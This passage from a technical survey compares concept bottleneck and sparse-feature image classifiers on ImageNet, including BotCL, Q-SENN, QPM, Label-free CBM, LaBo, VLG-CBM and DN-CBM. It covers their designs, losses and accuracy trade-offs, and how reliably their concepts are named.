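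A comparison with LIME and Grad-CAM, two post-hoc tools that mark the parts of a picture that mattered to a prediction, is weaker still. Sarkar and colleagues modified pictures according to these tools' explanations and passed them through the model, which classified 29.39% correctly for LIME and 47.48% for Grad-CAM. Their own concepts reached 59.73%, but that figure is the accuracy of a layer trained to classify from concepts, whereas the other two measure how well a classifier copes with altered pictures.

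### BotCL puts the concepts back in the path

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), also learn concepts without labels, but their model, BotCL, predicts the class from the concept scores alone. Its final layer is ŷ = Wt, where t holds those scores.

Each of BotCL's concepts has a learned vector, called a prototype. The model compares the prototype with the backbone's features at every position in the picture, which gives an attention map showing where the concept appears. It then adds up the map and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

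tₖ = tanh(Σₘ aₖₘ)

Here aₖₘ is the attention of concept k at position m, so a user can see where the model found a concept as well as how high it scored. Further loss terms push the scores towards 0 or 1, make each concept look similar across images, and keep the concepts distinct.

Wang and colleagues tried a decoder like SENN's and found that it suited handwritten digits but not photographs. Strokes in a digit have fairly fixed positions, while the objects in a photograph can be anywhere, so a short list of concepts doesn't hold enough information to reconstruct the image. They used a contrastive loss instead. It rescales the scores to between −1 and 1, multiplies the score vectors of two pictures, and rewards a high product if the pictures belong to the same class and a low one if they don't.

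For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used 50 concepts and only the first 200 classes:

| Model, on the first 200 ImageNet classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 with an ordinary linear classifier | 78.6% |
| SENN | 67.3% |
| BotCL with a decoder | 72.0% |
| BotCL with the contrastive loss | 79.5% |

At this size, a bottleneck of unlabelled concepts did not reduce accuracy. But Wang and colleagues report that BotCL is less accurate than the ordinary network beyond 200 classes, and that training tends to fail when the number of concepts is large, so adding concepts is not a simple fix.

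The contrastive loss may be part of the problem. It needs pairs of pictures from the same class, which become rarer as the number of classes grows. A random batch of 256 pictures contains 32,640 pairs, of which about 163 share a class if there are 200 classes, but only about 33 if there are 1,000. The loss also uses the class labels, so it favours scores that identify the class, and these might not correspond to anything a person would recognise. On a synthetic dataset of known shapes, BotCL classified 99.8% of cases correctly, yet one concept usually covered several shapes.

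### An adversarial version on smaller pictures

*Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian, 2024) keeps Sarkar and colleagues' design but replaces the decoder with a generator, which produces a picture from the concept scores and random noise. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. The noise can supply details that the concepts leave out. Training takes 1.4 times as long as with the plain decoder.

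They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and passed over ImageNet because smaller datasets let them run more experiments in a reasonable time. The gains were small:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Concept-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Sarkar and colleagues | 91.68% | 90.86% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | 91.82% | 90.23% |
| CIFAR-100, Sarkar and colleagues | 64.46% | 44.65% |
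| CIFAR-100, adversarial version | 65.49% | 45.05% |

The CIFAR-10 result comes from the best of 21 configurations. Only two of them beat the original model's accuracy, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

On CIFAR-100, both models lose about 20 points of accuracy when they predict from the concepts, so the concept classifier must disagree with the ordinary one on at least a fifth of the pictures. On ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, Sarkar and colleagues reported a loss of only five points. ImageNet has more than twice as many training pictures per class, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that the 90% agreement on ImageNet may not hold on other datasets.

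### Q-SENN: five features per class

A different group of researchers made the classifier itself small enough to read, instead of adding a module beside it. An ordinary ResNet50 ends in a layer that connects 2,048 features to every class. Q-SENN keeps 50 of those features, treats them as its concepts, and connects each class to five of them on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues build it in four steps:

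1. They train an ordinary network with an extra loss that discourages important features from responding to the same region of a picture.
2. They select 50 features and fit a sparse final layer to them with an existing solver, glm-saga.
3. They keep the largest weights, 5,000 of them for 1,000 classes, and set every other weight to zero. The weights that remain all get the same size, so each feature counts for a class, against it or not at all.
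4. They freeze this final layer and retrain the backbone, so that the features adapt to the classes they now serve.

They then repeat the last three steps several times. Features shared by many classes tend to become more general during retraining. This exposes connections that were based on a coincidence in the data, and the next round can remove them.

Norrenbrock and colleagues describe the result as a SENN whose weights are the same for every image, which makes the stability penalty unnecessary. Since the prediction is the weighted sum, accuracy equals concept-only accuracy.

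The design needs fewer features than classes. Without that limit, a sparse layer can give each class its own feature, and the explanation becomes "goldfinch, because the goldfinch feature is active". Norrenbrock and colleagues saw this with two standard sets of pretrained ResNet50 weights. The newer set reached 66% on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class, and the older set reached 58% with 4.7. The newer network's explanations are short because its features already detect whole classes, so the lower feature count doesn't make them better explanations.

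### QPM: choosing the features by optimisation

In Q-SENN, some classes have more features than others and some features count against a class, which makes it awkward to compare two classes. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, so the score of a class is the sum of its five feature values.

They choose the features and the connections together, by solving a quadratic program. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d, and w_cd be 1 if class c uses it. The solver maximises

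Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − sᵀRs + bᵀs

The first term rewards connections where a_cd, the correlation between feature d and membership of class c, is high. The second penalises keeping similar features, with similarity measured by R. The third favours features that respond to a small region of the image. The model must keep 50 features and use five for each class, and no two classes can use the same five. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features out of 50, far more than the 1,000 classes need.

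For ImageNet, this means about two million yes-or-no decisions. Norrenbrock and colleagues relax some constraints and add them back where a solution violates them. The solver usually takes around 11 hours on an ordinary processor. They then retrain the backbone for 40 passes over the data.

| Final layer on a ResNet50 | ImageNet accuracy | Features in total | Features per class |
|---|---|---|---|
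| Ordinary | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Sparse, without retraining the backbone | 58.0% | 1,627 | 5 on average |
| SLDD-Model, the forerunner of Q-SENN | 72.7% | 50 | 5 on average |
| Q-SENN | 74.3% | 50 | 5 on average |
| QPM | 74.2% | 50 | exactly 5 |

These are the best ImageNet results in this line of work, and the models' predictions do pass through the explanation. Retraining seems to make these results possible. A sparse layer on an unchanged backbone loses 18 points, while the retrained models lose 2 to 3.5 points with far fewer features. This supports the original argument for training the classifier and the explanation together, although Sarkar and colleagues' model benefited little from joint training.

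The simple sums make some errors predictable. In QPM, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ only in the one for the head. The shared features cancel out, so only the head feature affects which breed scores higher. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a Doberman whose head is out of the picture, which the model classifies as a Rottweiler. This is one example they picked themselves, but few explanations would let a user foresee a mistake like that.

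Sparse layers may also protect against misleading backgrounds. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB-200 in which each species has a typical background during training but not during testing. With a ResNet50, the ordinary network reached 39.4% accuracy on this dataset and a jointly trained CBM reached 36.9%, while Norrenbrock and colleagues report 67.3% for Q-SENN. They attribute this to the model having too few connections to learn all the coincidences in the training data.

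### What the features stand for

With 1,000 classes, 50 features and five features per class, QPM assigns each feature to 100 classes on average. Retraining pushes the feature to respond to all of them, whether or not they have anything visible in common. In the worst case, the five features would identify a class but not describe what it looks like.

There is some evidence against the worst case. The solver starts from correlations that already exist in the trained network, so similar classes should tend to receive similar features. Norrenbrock and colleagues checked this on the 25 pairs of CUB-200 species that are most alike according to human attribute labels. They divided each pair's similarity in the model by its similarity in the labels. QPM scored 47.9%, which is less than half of the similarity in the labels but more than the 34.0% for the ordinary network and 23.4% for Q-SENN.

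The ImageNet measurements are less informative. QPM scores 99.1% on class-independence, the share of a feature's activity that falls outside its main class. This score rules out features that detect a single class but shows little else, because a feature that responded equally to 100 unrelated classes would score 99%. Q-SENN's features were more spread out over the image than QPM's (82.0% against 64.1%) and separated more cleanly into "present" and "absent" (92.6% against 89.3%).

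Norrenbrock and colleagues think some features probably respond to several unrelated things. They did not measure whether individual features match human concepts, because they consider this too hard to quantify for models of this kind.

Later versions extend the design but do not remove this difficulty. *CHiQPM* (2025) adds hierarchical explanations and can return a set of related classes instead of a single guess. It sizes these sets by conformal prediction, which makes them contain the true class with a chosen frequency. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy for compact models, and sets on ImageNet about as efficient as those from methods that allow unrelated classes. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts QPM to visual foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use.

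None of these models names its features. For Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues tried to add names afterwards by using CLIP to check which phrases fit the pictures that activate a feature. They tested this on CUB-200, using the human labels to rank all 312 attributes by how well they matched each feature. CLIP's top match ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, it ranked between second and third on average. CLIP therefore often found roughly the right description within a type, but was much less reliable at picking the best one from the whole list.

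## Second approach: let language and vision models supply the concepts and labels

CLIP was only moderately good at naming Q-SENN's features, which were not trained to match any phrase. Another group of methods names the concepts before training the concept layer. A language model writes the list of concepts, a vision-language model or an object detector labels the images with them, and the concept layer learns to reproduce those labels.

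Pretrained models can now produce the concept list and labels that ImageNet lacked, using little more than the images and class names, without human annotators. The method isn't specific to ImageNet, so it should work for any dataset whose class names a language model knows. Mistakes in the concept list are also quick to fix. CLIP can score every training image for a new concept in seconds once its image vectors are on disk, and retraining the layers after the backbone takes a few hours.

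### From class names to 4,505 concepts

The best-known model of this kind is Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues present in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. Like Yuksekgonul and colleagues' earlier post-hoc CBM, it has a frozen backbone. Post-hoc CBM could also do without concept labels, but only if its backbone was CLIP's image encoder. Label-free CBM can use any network as its backbone because it uses CLIP as a teacher during training.

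The list of concepts comes from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 receives three prompts for each class: one for the most important features for recognising it, one for the things most commonly seen around it, and one for its superclasses, or broader categories. Each prompt contains two worked examples, such as a goldfish with a "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". GPT-3 answers every prompt twice because its answers vary. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this produces about 9,000 different concepts.

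Five filters then remove:

1. concepts longer than 30 characters;
2. concepts too similar to a class name, which would allow explanations like "cat, because it is a cat";
3. near-duplicates of other concepts;
4. concepts that don't get a high CLIP score even on the training images that fit them best;
5. concepts that the concept layer fails to learn.

The second and third filters compare phrases by the cosine similarity of their text vectors, with limits of 0.85 and 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the five filters cut the list from 177 concepts to 142. They removed "a cat" and "4 wheels" (the list already had "four wheels"), but also "legs", which is odd because six of the ten classes are animals. The ImageNet model ends up with 4,505 concepts.

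### Teaching the concept layer to match CLIP

CLIP next scores every training image against every concept. This produces about 5.8 billion scores for ImageNet, 14 times the 400 million judgements that people would have had to make. The scoring takes little compute because CLIP encodes each image and each concept phrase only once.

The concept layer is a single linear layer. With a ResNet50 as the backbone, it turns 2,048 features into 4,505 concept scores. Training adjusts its weights until each concept's scores rise and fall across the images in the same way as CLIP's. If qᵢ is the list of the layer's scores for concept i over all images, and Pᵢ is the list of CLIP's scores for the same concept, the loss is

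L = −Σᵢ (q̄ᵢ³ · P̄ᵢ³) / (‖q̄ᵢ³‖ ‖P̄ᵢ³‖)

The bars mean that each list has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each number is then cubed. Without the cubes, this would be the ordinary cosine similarity between the two lists, with a minus sign so that training increases the similarity.

The cubes concentrate the loss on the images that show the concept most clearly. Suppose one image is three standard deviations above the mean for "striped" in both lists, and another is one above. In the ordinary cosine, the first image contributes nine times as much as the second (3 × 3 against 1 × 1). With the cubes, it contributes 729 times as much (27 × 27 against 1). This weighting makes sense for concepts that are absent from most images, where small differences in CLIP's scores are mostly noise.

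Oikarinen and colleagues tested the similarity function on a ResNet50's output neurons, each of which detects a known ImageNet class. They measured how often the function picked the right class name, using the ImageNet validation images. The plain cosine was right 15.9% of the time and the cubed version 87.4%. An existing function, SoftWPMI, was right 95.0% of the time, but it can't serve as a training loss because it is not differentiable.

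After training, the fifth filter deletes every concept whose similarity to CLIP's scores on held-out images is below 0.45, a threshold the researchers chose by hand.

### Fitting a sparse final layer for a thousand classes

The final layer connects 4,505 concepts to 1,000 classes, which makes 4.5 million possible weights. To keep explanations short, Label-free CBM sets nearly all of them to zero. It minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty called the elastic net:

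λ [ (1 − α) ½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁ ]

Here W holds the final layer's weights, ‖W‖² is the sum of their squares and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The ‖W‖₁ term pushes every weight toward zero with the same strength, however small the weight is, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. The squared term pushes less as a weight shrinks, so on its own it would leave thousands of tiny weights. Label-free CBM sets α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely the ‖W‖₁ term, and chooses λ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

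Standard training by gradient descent handles this penalty badly. It estimates each step from a small random batch of images, and the noise in those estimates keeps pushing small weights away from zero. Label-free CBM uses glm-saga, the solver that also fits Q-SENN's final layer, which Wong, Santurkar and Madry built for sparse layers on deep networks. It takes its name from SAGA, an optimisation method with two features that help here:

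- SAGA remembers the most recent gradient for every training image and uses the average of these to cancel most of the noise. For a linear layer, it only has to store one number per image and class. On ImageNet that is 1.28 billion numbers, or about 5 gigabytes.
- After each step, SAGA moves every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount, and sets it to exactly zero if it would cross over. If the amount is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.49 and a weight of 0.008 becomes 0.

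The problem is also easier than training a network. The backbone and the concept layer no longer change, so the concept scores stay fixed, and a linear layer with this penalty has no poor local solutions where the solver could get stuck. A long concept list can still cause difficulties. When Oikarinen and colleagues turned off the filter for near-duplicates, the ImageNet list grew to 6,515 concepts, and the model became less sparse and less accurate (70.90%). They suspect that the solver found a worse solution. With no filters, the data did not fit into memory.

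A full run on a single Tesla P100, a graphics card from 2016, took from a few minutes to 20 hours, depending on the dataset. Most of that time went into computing the backbone's features and CLIP's vectors, which later runs can reuse. Training the layers took less than four hours on every dataset.

### Where Label-free CBM loses accuracy

Label-free CBM reaches 71.95% on ImageNet, 4.2 points below the ResNet50 on which it is built. The paper's comparisons make it possible to split that loss between the concepts and the sparsity:

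| Final layer | On the backbone's 2,048 features | On the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.13% | 74.09% |
| Sparse, 25 to 35 weights per class | 74.35% | 71.95% |

Adding a concept layer lowers accuracy by 2.0 to 2.4 points, and making the final layer sparse lowers it by about as much again. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from the sparse models that the CBM "does not reduce accuracy", although on ImageNet it is 2.4 points less accurate than the sparse layer without concepts. On Places365 it is more accurate (43.68% against 38.46%).

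Q-SENN is more accurate (74.3%) on the same kind of backbone, but it retrains the backbone and its features have no names. Two to three points of accuracy seem worth losing for explanations that people can read, provided the names are right.

Readable weights also let people improve the model by hand, which is unusual for an ImageNet classifier. In one picture, Label-free CBM mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. The concept "made of rope or string" had a high score, and hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, so the researchers raised that concept's weight for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets. Five such edits, which changed ten weights, corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and made 17 others wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%. The researchers chose the edits using the same validation images, so the gain on new images is probably smaller.

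Such edits cannot fix every error. For example, the model confuses barn spiders with European garden spiders because no concept on its list separates them. The pattern that distinguishes them may be hard to put into words.

### LaBo: fifty concepts for every class

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, which uses CLIP more directly. CLIP's image encoder is the backbone and CLIP's scores are the concept scores, so there is no concept layer to train. Oikarinen and colleagues describe Label-free CBM as the first CBM at ImageNet scale, but the two projects overlapped, and LaBo also has ImageNet results.

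LaBo starts with far more text. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class in answer to prompts about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. T5, a smaller language model, splits them into short phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". LaBo then removes class names. GPT-3 cost about $0.20 and took five minutes per class, or $200 and three and a half days for ImageNet.

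From these phrases, LaBo selects 50 concepts for each class y. It looks for the set C_y that maximises

F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum runs over the selected concepts. D(c) is high if a concept fits only a few classes. To compute it, LaBo averages CLIP's score for the concept over the images of each class, scales these averages to add up to 1, and takes the negative entropy. A concept that fits only one class gets 0, one that fits two classes equally gets −0.69, and one that fits all 1,000 equally gets −6.9.

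The second sum takes each of the class's candidate phrases c₁, selected or not, and adds its similarity φ to the closest selected concept c₂. This rewards variety. Once "white chest" is in the set, including a similar phrase like "pale breast" adds little to the sum.

There are too many possible sets of 50 to check them all, but F is submodular, meaning that a concept adds less to F the more concepts the set already contains. For submodular functions that never decrease as concepts are added, a greedy search comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. LaBo therefore starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the concept that raises F the most.

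Fifty concepts for each of 1,000 classes make a bottleneck of 50,000 concepts, and LaBo connects every concept to every class. The final layer then has 50 million weights, about twice as many as an entire ResNet50. A softmax function makes all of them positive, so none is exactly zero and no concept can count against a class. Training begins with higher weights between each class and the concepts that GPT-3 wrote for it. This is a useful head start when there are few images:

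| Training images per ImageNet class | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.09% | 42.25% |
| 2 | 57.43% | 55.71% |
| 4 | 62.94% | 64.80% |
| 16 | 72.60% | 75.08% |
| all | 83.97% | 83.90% |

With one or two images per class, the text adds information that the images lack. With more images the probe overtakes LaBo, and with all of them the two are about level. LaBo's final lead of 0.07 points amounts to 35 of the 50,000 validation images, and Yang and colleagues also used those images to tune both models, so there is no good evidence that LaBo beats the probe. Matching the probe is also less impressive than it sounds, because a layer of 50,000 scores is much wider than the image vector it is computed from and may constrain the prediction very little.

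### Accuracy hardly depends on the list

A better list of concepts barely improves accuracy when the classifier is trained on all of ImageNet, which suggests that the language model's knowledge is not what makes this approach work.

Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that mostly handles single common words. For "great white shark", they had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately. Accuracy fell only from 71.95% to 71.52%. Yang and colleagues tried several sources for LaBo's concepts:

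| Source of LaBo's concepts | Accuracy with 1 image per class | Accuracy with all images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 51.09% | 83.97% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 43.12% | 83.96% |
| WordNet definitions | 49.37% | 83.93% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 48.76% | 84.07% |

The concept list matters when training images are scarce. With plenty of images, the final layer can apparently classify well from almost any large set of concept scores. This makes the approach robust, but it also means that high accuracy is not evidence of a good list.

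The concept list affects the explanations much more than the accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran GPT-3 again, accuracy was almost unchanged at 71.89%, but the classifier built from the new list could give quite different concepts and weights for the same picture. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* by generating five lists for CIFAR-100 with a newer language model and matching concepts with similar meanings. On average, two lists shared 48% of their combined concepts. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore explain the same prediction differently because of chance in the language model's output.

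ConceptNet has no entries for CUB-200 species such as the groove-billed ani, so accuracy on that dataset was 2.19% with its concepts, against 74.31% with GPT-3's. Class names can also be ambiguous. GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower called bird of paradise, so Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompts for the flower dataset. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine, and a concept list built from class names alone could easily mix them up.

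Oikarinen and colleagues also advise against using their method in specialised fields where CLIP is weak. For medical images with expert labels, they recommend the original CBM or another method that uses those labels.

### VLG-CBM: look for the concept in the picture

CLIP scores an image as a whole, so a picture of a goldfinch may score highly for "black crown" even if the bird's head is hidden, because the phrase is associated with goldfinches. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces these scores with labels from an object detector, which must locate the concept in the picture.

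VLG-CBM gets its candidate concepts from a language model, as Label-free CBM does. It labels pictures using Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a picture and a list of phrases and draws a box around whatever it finds for each phrase, with a confidence value. VLG-CBM discards boxes below a chosen confidence. A concept's label for a picture is 1 if at least one box remains and 0 otherwise. VLG-CBM also drops concepts that get no box in any picture, which should remove many that can't be seen.

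Checking every concept in every picture this way would take a lot of computation. Unlike CLIP, Grounding DINO processes the phrases together with the picture, so a list of several thousand phrases would take many passes per picture.

Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by checking each picture only for the concepts that the language model proposed for its class. If a class has about 20 concepts, ImageNet needs some 26 million checks instead of nearly 6 billion, and each picture needs only one short list of phrases. But VLG-CBM labels every unchecked concept as absent, even if it is plainly visible, so the labels partly encode the class.

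The concept layer then learns to predict these yes-or-no labels from the features of a frozen backbone, using a binary cross-entropy loss. Training also includes images cropped to a single box, with that box's concept as the only positive label. A crop of a bird's crown, for example, trains the layer to respond to the crown and not to the rest of the bird. After this training, glm-saga fits a sparse final layer as before.

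### The Multimodal CBM: weights computed from text

All of these models store a weight for each pair of concept and class, so adding a class requires retraining. Shi and colleagues' Multimodal CBM instead computes the weights from the class's name. It appeared in June 2026, and three of its four authors had worked on Label-free CBM or VLG-CBM.

The model has two concept layers on top of a frozen CLIP. One turns the image vector into concept scores, and the other turns the vector of a text, such as "American goldfinch", into scores for the same concepts. The text's score for "black crown" determines how much a black crown in the picture counts toward the label "American goldfinch", as the weight did in a CBM.

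To compute a class score, the model sets negative concept scores to zero, multiplies the image's and the text's scores concept by concept, and adds up the five largest products. It then divides the sum by the lengths of the two score vectors and multiplies by a learned constant. Zeroing the negative scores keeps entries like "NOT a rosy breast", which are common in Label-free CBM, out of the explanations. Unlike a sparse final layer, the model chooses the five concepts separately for each image and class.

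As in VLG-CBM, the image layer learns from the labels of an object detector that checks each image only for the concepts of its own class, but here the detector is OWLv2. The text layer learns from a sentence encoder, which measures how close each concept is in meaning to the class name, and its loss is Label-free CBM's cubed cosine. Both layers also learn from the classification loss, which has a weight of 0.2 in the total loss, against 0.8 for matching the concepts. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM instead finish training the concept layer before training the classifier. Training on both goals at once helps accuracy, as in the original joint CBM, but can distort the concept scores.

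On ImageNet, with 4,751 concepts and CLIP's large image encoder, ViT-L/14, the Multimodal CBM reaches 81.74%. One of the paper's comparisons gives 81.9%. A linear probe on the same encoder reaches 83.9%, so the gap is about two points. It is smaller on newer backbones:

| Backbone | Linear probe | Multimodal CBM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.9% | 81.7% | 2.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 85.3% | 83.8% | 1.5 |
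| SigLIP | 86.4% | 85.1% | 1.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 87.1% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 83.1% | 1.4 |

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so Shi and colleagues paired it with SigLIP2's.

They also tested how many concepts a thousand classes need, which small datasets couldn't show. They ranked the concepts by how strongly the class names activate them, kept only the top of the ranking and trained the model again:

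| Concepts kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 69.33% |
| 1,000 | 77.54% |
| 2,000 | 80.38% |
| 3,000 | 80.89% |
| 4,751 | 81.74% |

Cutting the finished model to its top 2,000 concepts without retraining gave 81.75% accuracy, so more than half of the list adds nothing to accuracy. Below about 1,000 concepts, accuracy drops quickly. These figures are for one ranking and one way of generating concepts, and a more carefully chosen list might need fewer.

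Computing weights from text also reduces the need for class labels. In one experiment, the model trained on ImageNet's pictures with CLIP's predictions in place of the true classes, and reached 74.7% accuracy. In another, it learned 15,000 general concepts from 12 million captioned web images, without training on ImageNet. It received the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes only when it was tested, and classified 66.1% of the pictures correctly. CLIP gets 75.3% without training on ImageNet. The gap is much larger on CUB-200, where the model reached 36.3% and CLIP 62.3%. Shi and colleagues suggest that a general vocabulary may lack the details that distinguish bird species.

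### CBM-Suite: a linear probe as teacher

Tapli and colleagues' CBM-Suite generates concepts as Label-free CBM does but trains its layers differently. Its concept layer is a small two-layer network with a non-linear step between the layers, because two linear layers in a row, as in Label-free CBM, are mathematically equivalent to one. The final layer learns from the true classes and from a linear probe on the same backbone. Through knowledge distillation, the CBM learns to reproduce the probe's scores for all classes, which can reflect similarities such as a husky's slight resemblance to a wolf.

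On ImageNet100 with a ResNet50, the two changes pull in opposite directions:

| Concept layer | Without the teacher | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The probe reached 91.30%. The non-linear step lowers accuracy by about five points, and using the teacher restores two to three of those points. Tapli and colleagues accept the loss because they want the prediction to depend on the concepts.

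CBM-Suite's best result on the full ImageNet is 81.56%, using CLIP to score the concepts and Perception Encoder, a recent model, as the backbone. The paper has no linear probe for the full dataset. On ImageNet100, the same pair reached 95.84%, 0.7 points below Perception Encoder's linear probe, but the gap is probably larger on 1,000 classes. Perception Encoder's probe was almost four points better than DINOv2's on ImageNet100, and Shi and colleagues measured 84.5% for a DINOv2 probe on the full ImageNet. If Perception Encoder also beats DINOv2 on the full dataset, CBM-Suite is at least about three points below its probe. This is a rough estimate because the two papers may have used DINOv2 models of different sizes.

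### Why these accuracies are not a ranking

Tapli and colleagues list CBM-Suite's ImageNet result next to the published figures for LaBo and Label-free CBM. The three models have different backbones, and they also differ in how many concepts go into each class score:

| Model | Backbone | Concepts per class score | ImageNet accuracy | Linear probe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | ResNet50 | about 35 | 71.95% | 76.13% | 4.2 |
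| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50,000 | 83.97% | 83.90% | none |
| Multimodal CBM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5 | 81.74% | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| CBM-Suite | Perception Encoder | not reported | 81.56% | not reported | unknown |

For Label-free CBM, the probe is the ResNet50's final layer, which was trained with the rest of the network. The figure of 50,000 concepts for LaBo is based on its default of 50 per class.

LaBo is 12 points more accurate than Label-free CBM, but nearly eight of those points are the gap between the two linear probes, which don't use concepts. Another two come from Label-free CBM's sparse final layer. All other differences between the methods, including the choice of concepts, together account for the remaining two points or so.

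LaBo and the Multimodal CBM share a backbone, so their accuracies are easier to compare. LaBo is two percentage points more accurate, but it adds up 50,000 terms, compared with five for the Multimodal CBM. When Shi and colleagues tested the methods with the same smaller CLIP backbone and about five concepts per class, LaBo's accuracy fell to 24.27%, while Label-free CBM reached 52.88%, VLG-CBM 59.74% and the Multimodal CBM 70.49%.

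## Third approach: extract concepts from a trained network and name them afterwards

A third group of methods starts with a network that already classifies well, breaks its features down into candidate concepts, and then names them. These methods extract the concepts first because a language model that lists concepts for "barn spider" has no access to the classifier's features. It may suggest a property that those features can't detect, and it may leave out the pattern that separates barn spiders from garden spiders.

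### The case against writing the list first

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) ask in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* how anyone could know in advance which concepts a trained network encodes. Methods that start from a list of concepts assume that the network encodes every concept on it.

Some listed concepts can't be learned from the pictures. For a dataset of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models suggested "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which doesn't appear in the data. Other concepts can be learned but don't help separate the classes.

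A trained network's own concepts should avoid both problems. The network computes them from pixels, so they are learnable, and it classifies with them, so they carry information about the classes. They could also include properties that people haven't thought of. De Santis and colleagues cite a study that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. *Discover-then-name* (Mahajan, 2026) adds that the approach is efficient because the extraction doesn't depend on the classification task, so one set of concepts can serve many tasks.

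The drawback is that a network's concepts need not match anything people have a word for.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

Single features rarely work as concepts, because one feature often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have features. Each concept gets a direction, meaning a particular mix of features, instead of a feature of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. The version that De Santis and colleagues use computes

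h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

Here a is the backbone's feature vector, h holds the units and â is the reconstruction. Training sets the weights W and the biases b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

Suppose a backbone has only two features but has to represent feathers, wheels and stripes. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart. If the encoder and the decoder both use these directions and the biases are zero, the units take these values:

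| Unit | Direction | Feathers only, a = (2, 0) | Stripes only, a = (−1, −1.74) | Both, a = (1, −1.74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| wheels | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stripes | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first feature is negative for both wheels and stripes, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the sparse autoencoder's units do. When feathers and stripes appear together, the correct units respond at only half strength because their directions overlap. The overlap matters less when few concepts are active at once, which the autoencoder's penalty on activity encourages.

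For ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to expand the 2,048 features of a ResNet50 into 8,192 units, of which an average of 39 were active per image. The network kept about 97% of its accuracy when its final layer received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original features. The reconstruction therefore loses little information, but this doesn't show that the units mean anything to a person. No single set of settings worked for every dataset, so the researchers tuned each SAE separately and looked at the images that most strongly activated randomly chosen units to judge whether the units made sense.

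### DN-CBM: name each unit by the nearest word

DN-CBM, from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), is the early form of this approach. It trains an SAE on CLIP's features for images from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, without needing the captions or any class labels. With CLIP's ResNet50, the SAE turns 1,024 features into 8,192 units.

Each unit c has a decoder vector p_c, which is its direction in CLIP's feature space. CLIP's text vectors lie in the same space, so DN-CBM can compare p_c with words directly. The vocabulary V contains the 20,000 most frequent English words, and the unit's name is the word with the highest cosine similarity:

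name(c) = argmax cos(p_c, T(v)), over all words v in V

where T is CLIP's text encoder. The units serve as the concept scores, and a linear final layer with a sparsity penalty learns to predict the classes from them. Rao and colleagues used the same units and names for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, DN-CBM came close to the linear probe:

| CLIP backbone | Linear probe | DN-CBM | LaBo | Label-free CBM |
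|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 72.9% | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 79.5% | 78.9% | 75.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 83.6% | 84.0% | not run |

These models had no limit on how many concepts they could use. Their bottleneck was also several times wider than the feature vector, as in LaBo, so matching the probe proves little.

The units' names are less reliable than the classifier's accuracy. Two units were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary corrected the names. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with well-known arch and suspension bridges, respectively.

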